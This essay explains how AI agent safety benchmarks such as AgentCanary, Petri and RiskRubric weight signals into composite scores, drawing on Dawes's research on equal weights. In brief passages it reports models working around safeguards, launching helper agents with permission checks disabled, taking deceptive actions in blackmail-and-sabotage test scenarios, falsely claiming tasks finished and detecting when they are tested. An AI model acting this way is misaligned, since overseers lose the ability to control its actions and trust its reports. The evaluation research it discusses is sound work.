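# When hand-weighted safety scores rank AI agents as well as learned ones, and when they fail

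## What is a composite safety score, and what would it mean for two of them to match?

A composite safety score is a single number that combines several measurements of how an AI agent behaves. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands, answering email, paying bills, or sometimes steering a robot. Evaluators record, among other things, how often an agent refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how often it follows instructions hidden in a web page. To turn these measurements into a ranking that helps people choose between agents, evaluators usually multiply each one by a weight and add up the results.

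An evaluator can weight all measurements equally, ask experts which ones matter most, or have a computer find the weights that best predict some outcome. Psychologists faced this choice long before AI evaluators did, and Robyn Dawes became known in the 1970s for showing that equal weights often predict almost as well as fitted ones. To ask whether the same is true for AI agents, we first have to define "almost as well". The phrase can mean at least three things, and two scores can match in one sense but not in another.

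### Building a score

A signal is one measured aspect of an agent's behaviour. A high value is good for some signals, such as the refusal rate on harmful requests, and bad for others, such as the success rate of prompt injection, an attack that places commands in text the agent reads. The evaluator therefore orients the signals so that higher always means safer, for instance by counting the injections an agent resisted. The evaluator also converts over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, into the share of harmless requests answered.

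The signals must next be put on a common scale. Suppose refusal rates run from 90 to 98 percent across the agents, while injection resistance runs from 50 to 90. In a plain average, injection resistance will determine nearly all of the ranking, because the agents differ much more on it. To prevent this, the evaluator standardises each signal by subtracting its mean across the agents compared and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread around that mean. Every signal then has mean zero and standard deviation one. An agent's score now depends on which other agents are in the comparison, so adding a sixth agent to a comparison of five changes the scores of the original five.

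The composite score is the weighted sum

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where x₁ to xₖ are the k standardised signals and w₁ to wₖ their weights. Equal weights (also "unit weights") give every signal the same w. Expert weights differ from signal to signal according to people's judgement of importance. Equal and expert weights are both hand-set, since nobody fits them to outcomes. Learned weights do come from outcomes. To get them the evaluator needs a criterion, meaning the thing that the score ought to predict, such as later incidents, and then picks the weights that bring S closest to it. The standard method is least-squares regression, which makes the sum of the squared gaps between prediction and criterion as small as possible. The correlation between a score and the criterion is the score's validity.

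The table illustrates this with five invented agents. The first three columns of figures are percentages, already oriented. The last column gives the number of serious incidents each agent caused in the following year.

| Agent | Harmful requests refused | Injections resisted | Harmless requests answered | Equal weights | Expert weights | Learned weights | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
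| Ash | 96 | 90 | 95 | **1.18** | 0.92 | 0.63 | 5 |
| Birch | 98 | 80 | 85 | 0.71 | **1.13** | **0.72** | 3 |
| Cedar | 94 | 70 | 90 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Dogwood | 92 | 50 | 80 | −0.94 | −0.85 | −0.25 | 7 |
| Elm | 90 | 60 | 75 | −1.18 | −1.27 | −1.47 | 8 |

Ash refuses 96 percent of harmful requests. The mean is 94 and the standard deviation is 2.83, so its standardised value is 0.71. Its standardised value on each of the other two signals is 1.41. With equal weights of one third, its composite score is 1.18. Averaging the raw percentages without standardising them would reverse the bottom two places, putting Elm at 75 and Dogwood at 74.

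The expert weights are 0.7 for refusing harmful requests, 0.2 for resisting injections and 0.1 for answering harmless requests. Regression on the incident counts, with fewer incidents counted as better, gives 0.74, −0.46 and 0.53. On its own, injection resistance correlates with fewer incidents (0.56), but it overlaps so heavily with the other two signals that the regression gives it a negative weight. Five agents are far too few to estimate three weights reliably. Fitted weights also look better on the data used to fit them than on new data, so statisticians ask for cross-validation, which tests the weights on cases left out of the fitting.

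### Three ways to match

One meaning of "match" is that two scores rise and fall together, which Pearson correlation measures. To calculate it, we multiply each agent's distances from the mean on the two scores, add up the products, and rescale the sum so that 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means no such relation. Two scores can be strongly correlated and still rank different agents first. The equal-weight and expert-weight scores have a correlation of 0.97, but the equal weights put Ash first and the expert weights put Birch first.

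Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the agents, not the sizes of their scores. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Ash and Birch each move by one place, so the result is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of agents that both scores put in the same order, here nine out of ten, or 90 percent. All three measures look reassuring because Dogwood and Elm are so far behind on everything that any sensible weights will rank them last. Without those two, and with the remaining scores unchanged, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.76.

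The correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction. The learned score and the expert score rank all five agents in the same order, but their correlation is only 0.91, lower than the 0.97 above.

A second meaning of "match", and the one that matters most in the psychological literature, is that two scores predict the criterion equally well. The equal-weight score has a validity of 0.72, the expert-weight score 0.74, and the learned score 0.81 on the data used to fit it. By this standard, equal and expert weights are nearly interchangeable, even though they rank different agents first. Cedar, which caused the fewest incidents, ranks third on every score in the table.

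The remaining meaning, and the strictest, is that the two scores pick the same agent. It is the only one that matters to a buyer who will deploy a single agent. The candidates for first place are the agents on the Pareto frontier, those that no other agent matches on every signal and beats on at least one. Ash beats Cedar, Dogwood and Elm on all three signals, so no set of positive weights can put any of them first. Only Ash and Birch are on the frontier, and the weights only determine which of those two ranks first. In standardised units, Birch leads Ash by 0.71 on refusing harmful requests and trails by 0.71 on injections and by 1.41 on harmless requests. Birch therefore wins whenever the weight on refusals exceeds the weight on injections plus twice the weight on harmless requests. The expert weights meet that condition, with 0.7 on refusals against a total of 0.4 for the other side. Weights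 of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would tie the two agents.

### How current evaluations set their weights

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. It tested twelve models as agents on a base set of 496 tasks in which something can go wrong because of a malicious user, a poisoned email, a tampered memory, a malicious add-on or an ambiguous instruction. Each run can earn up to three scores between 0 and 1. Outcome safety measures whether the harm happened, security awareness whether the agent recognised the risk, and task utility whether it did the legitimate part of the job. A language model reads the full record of what the agent did and assigns each score using a rubric, a written list of what to check.

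The total is a weighted sum, and the weights vary with the kind of task. Tasks that combine an honest request with a hidden danger use 0.6 for outcome safety and 0.2 each for awareness and utility. When the user's own request is the attack, there is no honest job to complete, so utility gets 0, outcome safety 0.7 and awareness 0.3. For ambiguous instructions with no attacker, outcome safety is the entire score. Li and colleagues give outcome safety the most weight because it directly verifies whether harm was prevented. That is a sound reason for making it the largest weight, but it does not explain why they chose 0.6 rather than 0.5 or 0.8. These are expert weights, which nobody fitted to an outcome.

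The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks and the spread of the scores, neither of which appears in the published weights. A plain average over all 496 tasks would give outcome safety about 65 percent of the total weight, awareness 19 percent and utility 16 percent, and adding more tasks of one kind would change those shares. Spread matters because the three scores are summed without being standardised. A weight of 0.6 on a score with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves the total only as much as a weight of 0.2 on a score with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the tested agents had similar outcome safety scores but very different utility scores, utility could decide the order despite its small weight.

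*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure whether a robot system stays within its permissions, recovers safely from failures, survives software updates and leaves a usable record. It combines 18 metrics into four family scores, and those into one total. That makes 22 weights, which Qin and colleagues say they have not calibrated on data. By default, every family counts for a quarter of the total and every metric counts equally within its family. In their worked example, two kitchen robots both deliver a mug, but one opens a cabinet it had no permission to open, while the other asks first. The first robot's capability score is 0.58, the average of 0.75, 0 and 1, and the second robot's is 1.0.

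The families have equal weight but differ in size. The capability family has three metrics and the accountability family has six, so each capability metric carries 8.3 percent of the total and each accountability metric 4.2 percent. Whoever groups the metrics into families is therefore also deciding how much each metric matters, perhaps without noticing. Qin and colleagues advise future users to compare the rankings under equal, capability-heavy and accountability-heavy weights and to report any reversals. This is sensible because nobody can justify each weight individually.

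Petri, the most widely used of the three systems, is an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, acts out scenarios with the model under test, and another, the judge, grades the transcripts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in October 2025 and compared models on an overall "misaligned behavior" score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, and has used it to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

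Petri's overall score for misaligned behavior is probably a separate judgement by the judge model, not a weighted average of other scores. Anthropic's announcement presents "misaligned behavior" as one of Petri's default scoring dimensions, alongside deception and sycophancy. The documentation for Petri's *Scorer* lists 36 dimensions, each of which the judge grades from 1 to 10, and gives no rule for averaging them. None is called "misaligned behavior". The closest is "concerning", for a model that does something concretely concerning or dangerous. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, which covers newer work on Petri, describes "concerning" as a holistic dimension that draws on the others, so its researchers keep every dimension in the judge's instructions when they ask for it. The published overall scores also can't be an average of the three other dimensions on the same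 chart, because they ran from about 0.15 to 0.44 while those three all stayed below about 0.08. The judge model does weigh deception against, say, sycophancy, but it does so internally, where no one can read off or change the weights.

Someone who wants an explicit weighted score from Petri has to build it. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has 38 dimensions, and a higher score is worse on most of them but better on a few, such as "admirable". Others grade the test itself, for example whether the auditor mishandled the scenario, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check these first. An average of all 38 would mix good conduct, bad conduct and problems with the test.

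In a more recent comparison, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, rates Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5, another Claude model, on overall misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5.1 goes along with human misuse somewhat more readily, but it is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. An explicit formula that gave enough weight to those last two behaviours would reverse the ranking.

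### Why a criterion is hard to find

If evaluators knew how much harm each agent went on to do, they could easily settle arguments about weights by fitting the weights to that harm, or at least by checking which hand-set weights predict it best. In practice they have little such data. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use caught it working around safeguards, or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Tests built to provoke bad behaviour can also find very little of it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from a suite of scenarios in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail and sabotage.

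Incident counts are an unreliable way to compare agents when incidents are rare. If one agent causes trouble once in 10,000 completions on average and another does so twice as often, then over 10,000 completions each, the worse agent will show no more incidents than the better one about four times in ten. The difference between Birch's 3 incidents and Ash's 5 in the table above could easily be luck. The counts also depend on how closely developers watch their agents and what they report. Anthropic is only now setting up a regular process for publishing, outside its system cards, what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Until developers watch and report in the same way, a low count may mean that an agent is safe or that its developer wasn't looking closely.

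Test results cannot simply take the place of incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Sonnet 4.5 before release, cautioned in the same system card that its figures showed only how models differed in settings designed to probe for the behaviour, not how often it would occur in normal use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. Relative differences are enough for a ranking if they carry over from the test to ordinary use, but they may not, since many models can now detect when they are being tested.

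The remaining option is judgement, by people or by a model. People can read transcripts and say which agent behaved worse, but Petri 2.0 produced 362 transcripts for each model, and reading them all is slow. So evaluators mostly use human verdicts to check a model judge, then have the judge grade the rest. *Improving audit realism* did this for one dimension, a model's remarks that it might be in a test. It compared the judge's grades with human annotations, changed the judge to grade this dimension separately from the others, and kept the two judge models that agreed best with people. This is a good procedure, and it shows how much the grades can depend on how the judge is asked.

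Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of an earlier Anthropic report, objects that the evaluators came largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Petri 2.0 reduced this problem by using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but models from different companies may still share blind spots. An evaluator who learned weights by fitting Petri's narrower dimensions to its "concerning" grade would find out how the judge model combines those dimensions, but not whether they combine the same way to produce harm in the world. Finding that out would take incident records, which evaluators lack.

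## What did the studies of clinical and statistical prediction find about simple weights?

Psychologists had records of how each case turned out, which AI evaluators mostly lack. They knew which students had done well, which parolees had gone back to prison and which patients had proved to be psychotic, so they could combine the same facts in several ways and see which way predicted best. They found that a formula predicts better than an expert who judges the case as a whole, and that a formula with equal weights predicts about as well as one with fitted weights. People often confuse these two findings. More than a hundred studies bear on the first and far fewer on the second. The first does not prove the second, because a formula with equal weights could predict better than every expert and still do much worse than one with weights fitted by regression.

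### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, started the debate in 1954 with a book that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. He reviewed roughly 20 studies, and according to Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. Clinicians hardly ever improved on the formulas, although clinical psychologists had expected formulas to supply a baseline that an experienced clinician would beat.

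Meehl proposed two rules for comparing experts with formulas fairly. Both must work from the same data, and the formula must be judged on cases that weren't used to build it. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) illustrates the usual result, that the formula predicts better, with parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers there rated each prisoner's prospects, and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for instance by committing a crime or absconding. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using three facts that the interviewers also had (the type of offence, the number of convictions, and recent violations of prison rules) reached a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak.

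*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies, in which the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour, found that formulas were only about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in the rest the gap was small or favoured the clinician.

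*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with experts in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. For job performance, formulas had an average validity of 0.44 and experts 0.28. The gap was similar for results in job training (0.31 against 0.16, from only two samples) and smaller for university grades (0.58 against 0.48) and career advancement (0.42 against 0.36). For academic outcomes other than grades, there was almost no gap (0.47 against 0.46). These figures assume that an organisation keeps refining its weights as data come in. When Kuncel and colleagues estimated how weights fitted in one sample would do in the next, the formulas no longer did better than experts on career advancement and the non-grade outcomes. In one small sample, of 38 graduate students,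 faculty members did better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54).

Kuncel and colleagues counted both equal weights and regression as formulas, so their averages cannot show which of the two is better. But their list of studies shows that a formula without fitted weights can beat experts. In five of the nine samples on job performance, the formula was a plain unit-weighted composite, and it beat the experts in all five, by 0.07 to 0.12.

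Several of the exceptions come from medicine. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe two studies in which doctors predicted better than a formula, but the doctors had examined the patients and knew things that the formula left out. One of these formulas was a scoring system for intensive care, and its successor later predicted better than doctors which patients would survive to leave hospital. Experts have also done badly when researchers gave them a formula's answer and let them adjust it, though few studies have tried this. In one, researchers told people that, of two leading candidates for a baseball award, the player on the higher-placed team had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball apparently used this rule less than people who knew little, and they got fewer answers right. Both groups would have got more right if they had always followed the rule.

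### Equal weights against fitted ones

The second claim owes most to Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which called a weighted sum "improper" if nobody had optimised its weights. Sums with equal weights were included. His main example came from his own department at the University of Oregon, where in 1969 the faculty rated 111 graduate students on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The admissions committee had known each student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard entrance test), undergraduate grades, and how selective the student's college was. Dawes standardised these three measures and added them up, and the sum correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings. A sum using regression weights fitted on half the sample correlated 0.38 on cross-validation, and the committee's own ratings correlated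 0.19.

The Oregon data alone cannot establish that equal weights predict better than regression, or even better than the committee. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, so Dawes could compare its ratings with outcomes for only 23 of the 111 students. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval around the committee's 0.19 runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the equal-weight result of 0.48. The interval around 0.48 runs from about 0.32 to 0.61, which includes the figure for regression.

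Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had already set the Oregon result beside four others in 1974. The table gives the validities they found.

| What people had to predict | Human judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Regression, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | **0.46** | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.69 |
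| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | **0.48** | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | **0.97** | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in every row, and they beat cross-validated regression in three of the four rows where Dawes reports it. However, the five rows contain only three real tests of equal weights against regression. The two rows on Illinois grades concern the same 90 students, assessed by two groups of people, which is why the last three columns are identical. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers calculated each ellipse's "true" value with a formula that treated size, eccentricity and greyness alike, so equal weights were correct by design. In the three remaining comparisons, equal weights did better than regression on the samples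 of 90 and 111 students but worse on the sample of 861 psychiatric patients.

In the psychiatric sample, the task was to predict from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire whether a patient would later be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. Regression reached a correlation of 0.46 and equal weights 0.34, so regression accounted for nearly twice as much of the variation in diagnoses. Its weights also worked on new patients with no measurable loss of accuracy. This sample had about 78 cases per variable, compared with 37 at Oregon and 9 at Illinois, and Dawes thought regression did worse than equal weights elsewhere because there were too few cases per variable. In his 1972 paper he had advised people to use regression whenever they had a reasonable sample of known outcomes. He defended equal weights for situations where such a sample is small or missing.

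### What the experts contributed

To build a model of a judge, researchers record many of the judge's predictions and find the weights that best reproduce them. They then use the resulting formula in the judge's place, and it usually predicts better than the judge. It did so for all 80 of the Illinois students who predicted grades and for 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists in the psychiatric study. In 1971 Dawes thought this was because the model applies a judge's sound principles consistently, while the judge applies them unevenly when tired or bored, or after reading an unusually strong application.

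If that explanation were right, the judge's weights should have predicted better than weights chosen without expertise. To check, Dawes had a research assistant draw 10,000 sets of random weights for each example, fixing only their direction so that good grades could never count against a student. On average, the random weights beat the models of judges in three rows of the table and fell slightly behind in the other two. Dawes wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong." Much of what the models had taken from the experts was whether each variable should raise or lower the score, and once those directions are right, quite different weights tend to give similar scores.

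Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to measure and at coding it, but bad at combining the measurements. A study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, shows this difference. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded the features they thought important, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

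Coding includes choosing a sensible scale, which can determine whether a model beats the judge it copies. Dawes knew of only one published study in which models of judges had lost to the judges. In that study, bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74 percent right, and the models of them got 72 percent right. Another psychologist noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the models were more accurate than the officers they copied.

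Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the random-weights test on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's rating of the candidate's later job performance. Yu and Kuncel drew random positive weights in two ways, 10,000 times each. The first applied the same weights to every candidate, while the second drew new weights for each candidate to imitate a judge who weighs the qualities differently from case to case.

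| Way of combining the seven ratings | Company A (231 people) | Company B, first sample (195) | Company B, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Regression, same data | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
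| Regression, estimated for new candidates | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Random weights, kept the same for every candidate, beat the experts in 77 percent of the draws at Company A and in every draw at Company B. At Company B the experts did only slightly better than weights that changed at random with each candidate. Inconsistency hurt the experts' predictions more than a poor choice of weights would have.

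Yu and Kuncel tested their regression weights only on the data used to fit them, where no other weighted sum can predict better than regression. The last row of the table corrects for this with the formula that Kuncel and colleagues used in their meta-analysis to estimate performance in a new sample. After the correction, equal weights do better at Company A, regression does better in the larger sample from Company B, and the two tie in Company B's smaller sample. These are estimates, but they fit Dawes's finding that neither method is always better and that regression does best with more data.

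Experts can respond to unusual facts that no fixed set of weights can capture. In Meehl's example, a formula may predict from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg will predict otherwise. Yu and Kuncel accept that an expert may spot such a red flag. They argue that these cases are rare by definition and that people see red flags too readily, so over many decisions the experts' mistakes outweigh their insights. That argument depends on counting all mistakes alike, as a correlation more or less does, so it is weaker where a single missed red flag could be disastrous.

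### Predicting violence and reoffending

Risk assessment in criminal justice is the closest human parallel to scoring AI agents for safety. The outcome being predicted is a harm, serious cases are uncommon, and the usual tool is a checklist. Many checklists add one point for each risk factor, so whether to weight the items is a practical question for prisons and parole boards.

Grann and Långström (2007), in *Actuarial Assessment of Violence Risk*, studied 404 offenders in Sweden who had undergone forensic psychiatric examination. They first counted how many of ten established risk factors each offender had, such as previous violence, substance use problems and a young age at the first violent incident. They then weighted the factors in four ways, from a simple points method through two kinds of regression to an artificial neural network, and checked each version against new convictions for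 violence. The simpler weighting methods predicted no better than the plain count. The more complex methods fitted the original cases well but were less accurate on others.

In Washington State, by contrast, fitted weights predicted new violent felonies clearly better than a plain count did. The state used the Level of Service Inventory – Revised, a checklist of 54 yes-or-no items worth one point each. On cases not used for the fitting, the area under the curve was 0.69 with fitted weights and 0.63 with the plain count. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing would give 0.5. Part of the reason may be that, for a minority of the items, people who scored a point reoffended less. A plain count adds those points to the risk anyway, while regression can give them a negative weight. The Swedish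 researchers had only ten factors, all well established, so fitted weights had less to correct.

Grann and Långström suggest another reason why weighting achieved so little in their data. Most of the usual risk factors are weakly correlated with violence but don't cause it. If the correlations are all about equally weak, no item deserves much more weight than another.

### From people to AI agents

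That suggestion matters for AI because some safety signals can measure harm far more directly than others, as outcome safety does compared with security awareness in AgentCanary. If outcome safety also predicts later incidents much better, equal weights would dilute it with a weaker signal. None of the human studies had a predictor so close to the outcome, so their success with equal weights is weak evidence against giving outcome safety the largest weight.

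Dawes's method also requires that a higher value on each variable go with a better outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. Exam scores nearly meet this requirement, since a higher score hardly ever counts against a student. Some properties of AI agents do not meet it. Following instructions closely makes an agent safer when the user is honest but more dangerous when the user is the attacker. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving task utility out of the score when the user is the attacker. An evaluator who pooled all the tasks and gave utility the same weight throughout would add points for helping attackers, much as the Washington checklist added points for items that went with less reoffending.

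The finding about whole-case judgement applies most directly to Petri's overall "concerning" grade, which resembles the doctors' rating of severity. Petri's narrower grades resemble the features the doctors coded, so a fixed formula applied to them might predict trouble better than the overall grade does. But human experts did worse than formulas largely because they were inconsistent, and a language model may be more or less consistent than a person. Evaluators can easily check part of this by having the judge grade the same transcripts several times.

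The studies in Dawes's table also had larger samples, of 90 to 861 people, while AgentCanary tested 12 models. Twelve agents are too few to fit weights for more than one or two signals, and agents built on versions of the same model are hardly independent cases. This is a good reason to distrust fitted weights, but it does not make equal weights accurate. The available agents have usually passed their developers' safety checks, just as the Oregon students had all been admitted. Dawes warned that such selection narrows the range of each variable and can make the variables negatively correlated, since a student with poor grades needed some other strength to get in.

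Dawes defended correlation as the measure of success by arguing that most decisions mean picking the best few from a list, which depends on a good ranking. A department that admits 20 students loses little if the formula swaps the first and the second, because it admits both. But if a company deploys only one agent, the same swap would lead it to deploy the second-best.

The example in Dawes's article most like choosing an AI agent is the choice of a police bullet. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, civil liberties groups objected, and each side hired ballistics experts. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should do and the ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker, not cause serious injury, and not harm bystanders. They could not agree on weights for these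 three dimensions, so the psychologists proposed equal ones, and the city adopted a bullet that was better than the old one on all three. As is often the case with AI agents, there was no criterion to fit weights to, and equal weights were a compromise everyone could accept. Only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, so any positive weights would have chosen one of those eight. The scores for serious injury and harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect gave two-thirds of the weight to avoiding harm and one-third to stopping power.

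## Why do different weights often produce nearly the same ranking?

Random weights did well in Dawes's tests because two weighted sums of the same signals have a lot in common. If both sums give a signal a positive weight, an agent that does well on that signal gains in both. How much the sums have in common depends on how unequal the weights are, how many signals there are, and how strongly the signals correlate. When every pair of signals correlates equally, a short formula gives the exact amount.

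### How much two scores have in common

Suppose k standardised signals all have the same pairwise correlation, ρ. One evaluator adds them up to get E = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ, and another weights them unequally to get S. Let m be the mean of the unequal weights and c their standard deviation divided by m. The value of c measures how unequal the weights are, and it is 0 when they are all equal. If four signals get 20 percent each and four others get 5 percent each, the mean is 12.5 percent, the standard deviation is 7.5 percentage points, and c is 0.6.

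Every weight is m plus some deviation from m, so S splits into two parts:

S = mE + D, where D = (w₁ − m)x₁ + … + (wₖ − m)xₖ

The part mE ranks the agents exactly as equal weights do, and D is what the unequal weights add. D is uncorrelated with E. Each signal has the same covariance with E (covariance is correlation before rescaling), and the deviations in D sum to zero, so the covariances cancel out. The squared correlation between S and E is therefore the share of S's variance that comes from mE. The variance of mE is m²k(1 + (k − 1)ρ) and the variance of D is m²kc²(1 − ρ), which gives

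r² = 1 / (1 + c²(1 − ρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The table shows the results for eight signals with the weights above, rescaled so that m is 1. The last column gives pairwise agreement, which is 1 − arccos(r)/π if the scores are normally distributed.

| Correlation between signals (ρ) | Variance of E | Variance of D | Correlation of the two scores (r) | Pairs of agents in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
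| 0.3 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 83% |
| −0.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 73% |

Most of the change down the table comes from E. When signals correlate positively, an agent that is good on one tends to be good on the others, so the totals spread far apart and D seldom reverses their order. If the correlation is negative, each agent's strengths offset its weaknesses, so the totals bunch together and a modest change in the weights reorders them.

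The formula also works reasonably well when the correlations are only roughly equal. For the five invented agents, Ash to Elm, the correlations between the three pairs of signals are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Applied to their average, the formula gives a correlation of 0.97 between the equal-weight and expert-weight scores, which matches the direct calculation.

Adding signals brings the two scores closer together only if the signals correlate with each other. With ρ at 0.3 and c at 0.6, r is 0.93 for three signals, 0.96 for eight and 0.98 for twenty. If the signals are uncorrelated, r stays at 0.86 however many there are.

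### From similar scores to similar predictions

Some set of weights predicts a given criterion best. The validity of any other weighted sum of the same scores, meaning its correlation with the criterion, equals the validity of the best sum times the correlation between the two sums. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, built his analysis of equal weights on this relation.

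The criterion equals the best weighted sum of the signals plus an error. That error must be uncorrelated with every signal, since otherwise changing the weights would improve the prediction. Any other weighted sum of the same signals is therefore also uncorrelated with the error, so it can predict the criterion only to the extent that it correlates with the best sum. In the example of the five agents, the learned score has a validity of 0.81 and the equal-weight score correlates with the learned score at 0.89, so the equal-weight score has a validity of 0.81 × 0.89, or 0.72.

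If the best weights for eight signals have a c of 0.6 and the signals correlate at 0.3, equal weights keep 96 percent of the best validity, so a validity of 0.50 would fall to 0.48. If the best weights are half as unequal (c = 0.3), the loss falls from about 4 percent to 1 percent because the formula squares c. Decision researchers use the term "flat maximum" to describe how little validity changes as the weights vary near their best values.

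The flat maximum concerns how well scores predict, and it does not guarantee that two good scores rank the agents alike. Suppose two hand-set scores each correlate at 0.9 with the best score, so each keeps 90 percent of the best score's validity. If they differ from it in opposite directions, their correlation with each other can be as low as 0.62, and they would then order nearly three in ten pairs of agents differently.

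### RiskRubric's weights

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched RiskRubric in September 2025, which scores AI models from 0 to 100 and grades them from A to F. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced that it would also cover AI agents and the servers that connect models to tools, and that its weights would change. Security now gets 20 percent. Transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and "excessive agency" (whether a system stays within its scope) get 16 percent each.

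These weights have a c of only 0.09. If the six pillars are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the weighted score has a correlation of 0.996 with a plain average, and about 3 percent of pairs of agents would switch order. Any positive correlation between the pillars would bring the two scores even closer.

Arithmetic leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about correlations. RiskRubric's weighted score differs from the plain average by one-thirtieth of the gap between an agent's security score and the mean of its other five scores. An agent with 60 on security and 90 on everything else gets 84 with RiskRubric's weights and 85 with equal ones. That one-point difference matters only if another agent's score or a grade boundary falls within it.

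RiskRubric's original weights ranged from 5 percent for reputation to 25 percent for security. On the same assumptions, scores using those weights would have had a correlation of 0.94 with a plain average. The new version also replaces reputation, which mixed a vendor's track record with its model's behaviour, with excessive agency. Replacing a pillar can affect scores far more than the difference between weights of 16 and 20 percent. Two plain averages of six uncorrelated pillars have a correlation of only 0.83 if they share just five pillars.

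Catteddu says the scoring will also depend on whether the service is a model, an agent or a server, because their risks differ. Those adjustments would have to be large to have much effect. If security got half the total weight and the other five pillars a tenth each, the correlation with a plain average would fall to about 0.75.

### Wilks, and Einhorn and Hogarth

The idea that weights hardly matter began in mental testing. In *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938), the statistician Samuel Wilks considered how to weight variables when there is no criterion to fit the weights to, as is usual in AI evaluation. He proved that, with enough positively correlated variables, almost any two sets of weights give nearly the same result. This happens because, when ρ is positive, the term 1 + (k − 1)ρ in the formula grows with every added signal, so r approaches 1 as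 long as the weights do not also become more unequal.

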